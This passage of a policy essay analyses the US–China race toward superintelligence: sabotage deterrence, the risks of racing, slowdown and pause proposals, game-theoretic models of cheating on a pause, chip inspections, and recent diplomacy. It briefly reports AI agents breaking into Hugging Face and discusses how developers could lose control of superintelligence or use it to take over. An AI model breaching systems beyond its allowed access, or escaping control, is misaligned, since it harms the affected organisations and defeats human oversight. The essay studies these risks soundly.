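The proposal is mainly meant to deter fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge number of AIs design the next generation. Governments would discuss in advance what they would not tolerate and how they would escalate, starting with minor disruption. They would also inspect each other's data centres and avoid fortifying their own so heavily that a rival thought they were preparing to seek dominance. US labs could stay ahead under such a system, but they couldn't safely use their lead to get much further ahead.

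Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion by accepting the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. Those people believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If they are right, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival. It might then consider a limited attack on American data centres and chip factories less dangerous than letting the project finish. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war:

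- China doesn't realize what superintelligence could do, in which case the United States has nobody to race against.
- The United States hides the project, which would be difficult because of the electricity, chips and researchers it needs.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning, which requires a race so close that American labs have no time to spare for safety.

Spying makes the problem worse, because if China can steal American research, it may keep pace, and the United States gains little from racing. The tight security that a monopoly requires could make war more likely, since China has more reason to attack if it can't steal the research. A single isolated site would also be easier to destroy than many ordinary ones.

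Katzke and Futerman also think winning the race could be disastrous for the United States itself. AI would give a decisive advantage only if it improved extremely fast, which is also when its developers would be most likely to lose control of it. If the developers kept control, a handful of people would have the same advantage over the rest of the country, including its elected government.

The strength of this argument depends on what Beijing believes. A six-month lead would probably not be enough to disarm China, and if Beijing understood this, it would have less reason to risk a war. Mazarr says that in most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and don't expect a sudden, profound disadvantage.

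China would also need time to react. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that if AI improves too fast, China may not notice until it is too late, and if it improves too slowly, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage. China is therefore most likely to attack if the pace is in between. Even then, its spies might track American progress accurately but fail to predict what it would lead to.

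### Would either side know when to attack?

Mazarr's most serious objection to MAIM is that it would be destabilizing, because both sides would threaten war over ambiguous evidence. He also doubts that either side would know enough about its rival's AI to justify an attack. Superintelligence will probably arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no step will be the obvious one to stop. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, creating a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

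AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two ways the US could misjudge China's progress. American spies might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that a breakthrough was near. Or they might miss a new model design that needed few chips. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American policymakers. Better spying would help only partly, because an agent who can measure a lab's progress may also be able to steal its methods.

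Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect autonomous AI research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They argue that the danger of misjudging a rival comes from the race and would exist without MAIM.

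They are probably right that the danger exists either way, but that doesn't make sabotage a reliable deterrent. The shift to autonomous research is gradual and happens inside companies, so it is hard to detect from outside. Even METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, was very uncertain how much of the company's acceleration was due to AI, and a foreign spy agency would usually have much less information. The warning might also come late, since in Gan's 18-month run to superhuman AI, the leader is only about halfway after 15 months.

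*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that once AI projects could resist hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and that this situation would be dangerously unstable.

Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, keep investing so that it didn't fall decisively behind, and hide, disperse and defend its data centres so that no first strike could succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND paper, also proposes deterring conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient. Protecting data centres in this way is almost the opposite of MAIM, which depends on them remaining vulnerable. But Mazarr's plan wouldn't help preserve a US monopoly either, since the United States would be promising not to stop China by force.

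### Can the US afford to slow down?

If the United States can't stop China from developing superintelligence, it could at least use its lead to make AI safer. In his September essay, Amodei proposes three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

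Amodei was reacting partly to OpenAI's agents breaking into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in the summer. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He thinks an extra year or two for safety research before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger.

A year or two is longer than the eight or nine months that Chinese labs would probably need to catch up if American labs stopped. But Amodei wants to slow down, not stop. In Gan's simple formula, if about half of Chinese progress comes from copying, American labs could work at half speed and stay just ahead, but after a year their lead in ability would be about two fifths of its present size and still shrinking.

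How labs slow down also matters. Gan starts from a pessimistic scenario in which two countries racing at full speed have an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the leader alone limits its monthly risk, the chance rises to 97 per cent, because the limit slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and so lets the follower catch up. If the leader instead spreads the delay over the whole period, using 5 per cent of its compute for research and 25 per cent for safety, the chance falls to 41 per cent. The exact figures mean little because the scenario is invented, but they show how a safety rule in one country could backfire.

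Parrack answers Amodei's worry by arguing that American labs have enough of an advantage in compute to slow down without losing their lead. Parrack would limit the compute that labs use for research but let them keep selling and deploying AI. American labs could still use twice as much compute for research as their Chinese rivals, extend their lead and put the rest toward safety and security. A steadier pace might add little time overall if it avoided setbacks like those that delayed OpenAI in 2026.

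Parrack also considers how the plan could fail. China might pool its chips while American companies couldn't, export controls might break down, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. Pooling is probably the most serious risk, because it could give a Chinese national project almost as much compute as the leading American lab.

### Would any lead be large enough?

Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead over China as large as possible so they have room to slow down. But Qian found in Washington that supporters of this approach can't say how large a lead would be enough.

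Qian thinks the obstacle is mainly psychological. When tests show Chinese models behind, people point to some other Chinese advantage, such as engineers, electricity or data. Many of these advantages do little for frontier AI. For example, Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of the text on the web, so Chinese and American labs train on largely the same material. As long as people can find another reason to worry, "get ahead first" will remain an argument against slowing down, however large the US lead becomes.

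Abiri objects to dropping safety rules to stay ahead. He argues that a country that does so gives up protection permanently for a temporary lead, and that if its rivals do the same, all of them end up less safe. His argument is strongest if a lead of months has little military value. Someone who expects those months to decide who controls superintelligence would accept the loss of protection to keep the lead.

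President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*. He also called the safety warnings a "sick conspiracy", according to Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’*.

China's state-run Global Times rejected the proposal for a different reason, writing that it was meant to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology" and exclude China from the governance of AI, as quoted by the blogger Alberto. The accusation has some basis, because Amodei wants democracies to widen their lead before and while they slow down, though he does want to include China eventually. If Beijing accepted those terms, it would be agreeing to stay behind.

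Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei fears and wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. The answer would separate Amodei's worry about China from his belief that AI can be built safely without a pause.

### Plan A: giving up the monopoly on purpose

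The most detailed proposal for a pause that includes China is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project sets out in *AI 2040*. In the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. They pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. In the meantime they make all AI research public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The AI Futures Project recommends this plan but does not expect events to follow it closely.

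Plan A deliberately prevents a monopoly, including one held by an American company. The AI Futures Project fears that the winner of a race would have the only superintelligences for some months, and that a tiny group, or even one person, could then take over the world.

The two governments don't need to trust each other, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some of the plan's text. Under the plan, they would take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design and make them. They would trace existing chips through customer records and by looking for large data centres, then move them to licensed sites where each country's inspectors can check what the other is doing. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

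The forecasters expect inspectors to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If China hid the other 1.5 per cent of its current chips, it would have the computing power of about 42,000 Nvidia H100s. That might be enough to train a frontier model, but by Gan's square-root rule, research would run at only about an eighth of the speed it would with all the chips. The forecasters think a secret project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

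China might accept an enforced tie because it shares some of the same fears and is losing the race. The United States would give up more. To agree, American leaders would have to believe that their lead was too short or too dangerous to use, and Trump, at least, did not accept that in September.

The agreement might also collapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, three years after Russia suspended it. As methods and chips improve, training a dangerous model will also take less hardware, until a few scattered computers are enough and inspectors can no longer find them all. Astral Codex Ten therefore argues that the two countries should achieve what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

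### Would either country want to cheat?

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about cooperation because they think each country would prefer to stop if it knew the other had stopped. They call this a trust dilemma. Gan assumes instead that each would be tempted to continue in secret. The table below shows the value of each outcome to one country, with higher numbers being better. Katzke and Futerman's own table swaps the two figures for cases in which only one country races. This contradicts their explanation, so the figures below follow the explanation.

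| Outcome for one country | Katzke and Futerman | Gan |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries stop | 10 | 2.5 |
| It races while the other stops | 2 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 1 | 1.0 |
| It stops while the other races | 0 | 0.6 |

With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a country does better by stopping if it thinks the other is more than about 11 per cent likely to stop too. With Gan's, it always does better by racing unless the other country can catch it. Neither set of numbers is a measurement. Katzke and Futerman differ from Gan mainly on whether a government would consider superintelligence too dangerous to build even without a competitor.

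Katzke and Futerman also show how fear of a rival can lead a state to accept the risk of losing control of its own superintelligence. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. Inspections could change its decision by lowering the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 per cent.

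### Why an agreement weakens as chips improve

Gan finds that cheating becomes more attractive the longer both countries keep to a pause. Companies keep adding chips during the pause, so a country that secretly restarts later can move faster. In his main example, a follower that cheated on the first day would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. After one year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, even though the gap between the two countries' models would not have changed.

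The leader therefore has less and less time to discover the cheating and restart its own research. If inspectors find a violation at an average rate of m per month, the chance that they find it within w months is

1 − e^(−mw).

With Gan's numbers, a country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if the other side catches it in time, compared with 2.5 for honesty. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught reaches about 32 per cent. As the available time w shrinks, the inspections must become more intensive to keep the chance that high, and each country's bill goes up:

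| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the agreement after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0 to each country, so they abandon the agreement when its value falls below that. This happens after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months. The agreement could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but the countries would never sign it if monitoring cost twice as much. If both sides promised to do equal amounts of safety research, the agreement would last until month 25.5, because honest cooperation would be safer and therefore more valuable.

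The main example may be too optimistic because it assumes a very weak follower. If Chinese labs would need eight or nine months to catch up, as real chip counts suggest, Gan's results imply that the agreement would last only about six months. He also finds that an agreement between two countries with equal ability and compute can work only if a country that cheats would need a head start of at least about seven months to gain a decisive advantage.

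In other ways the example may be too pessimistic. It assumes that a country can cheat with its whole research programme, but under Plan A inspectors would watch almost all the chips, and a secret project could use only the few they missed. The example also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final level first after it restarts.

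The benefits of a pact are equally uncertain. In Gan's scenario, a 24-month pause by both countries cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 7 per cent, but only if the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI. If the follower's AI remains dangerous until the follower finishes too, the chance falls only to 79 per cent. A pause would therefore need to lead to a lasting arrangement for both countries' AI.

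### What Trump and Xi have agreed

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but didn't specify them, while China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control, as Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

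Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA found no mention of that agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

The incident channel could help with the danger that worries Rehman and colleagues, because a government that saw something suspicious could ask about it before acting. But human control of military decisions would not stop either country from building superintelligence, and "joint guardrails" could mean almost anything. An agreement like Plan A would require the two sides to count each other's chips and send inspectors into each other's data centres. Chinese inspectors would meet much more resistance than friendly ones, and even friendly inspections are proving difficult. Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but Zvi reports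 that the evaluators are getting less, partly because the labs want to protect their trade secrets.
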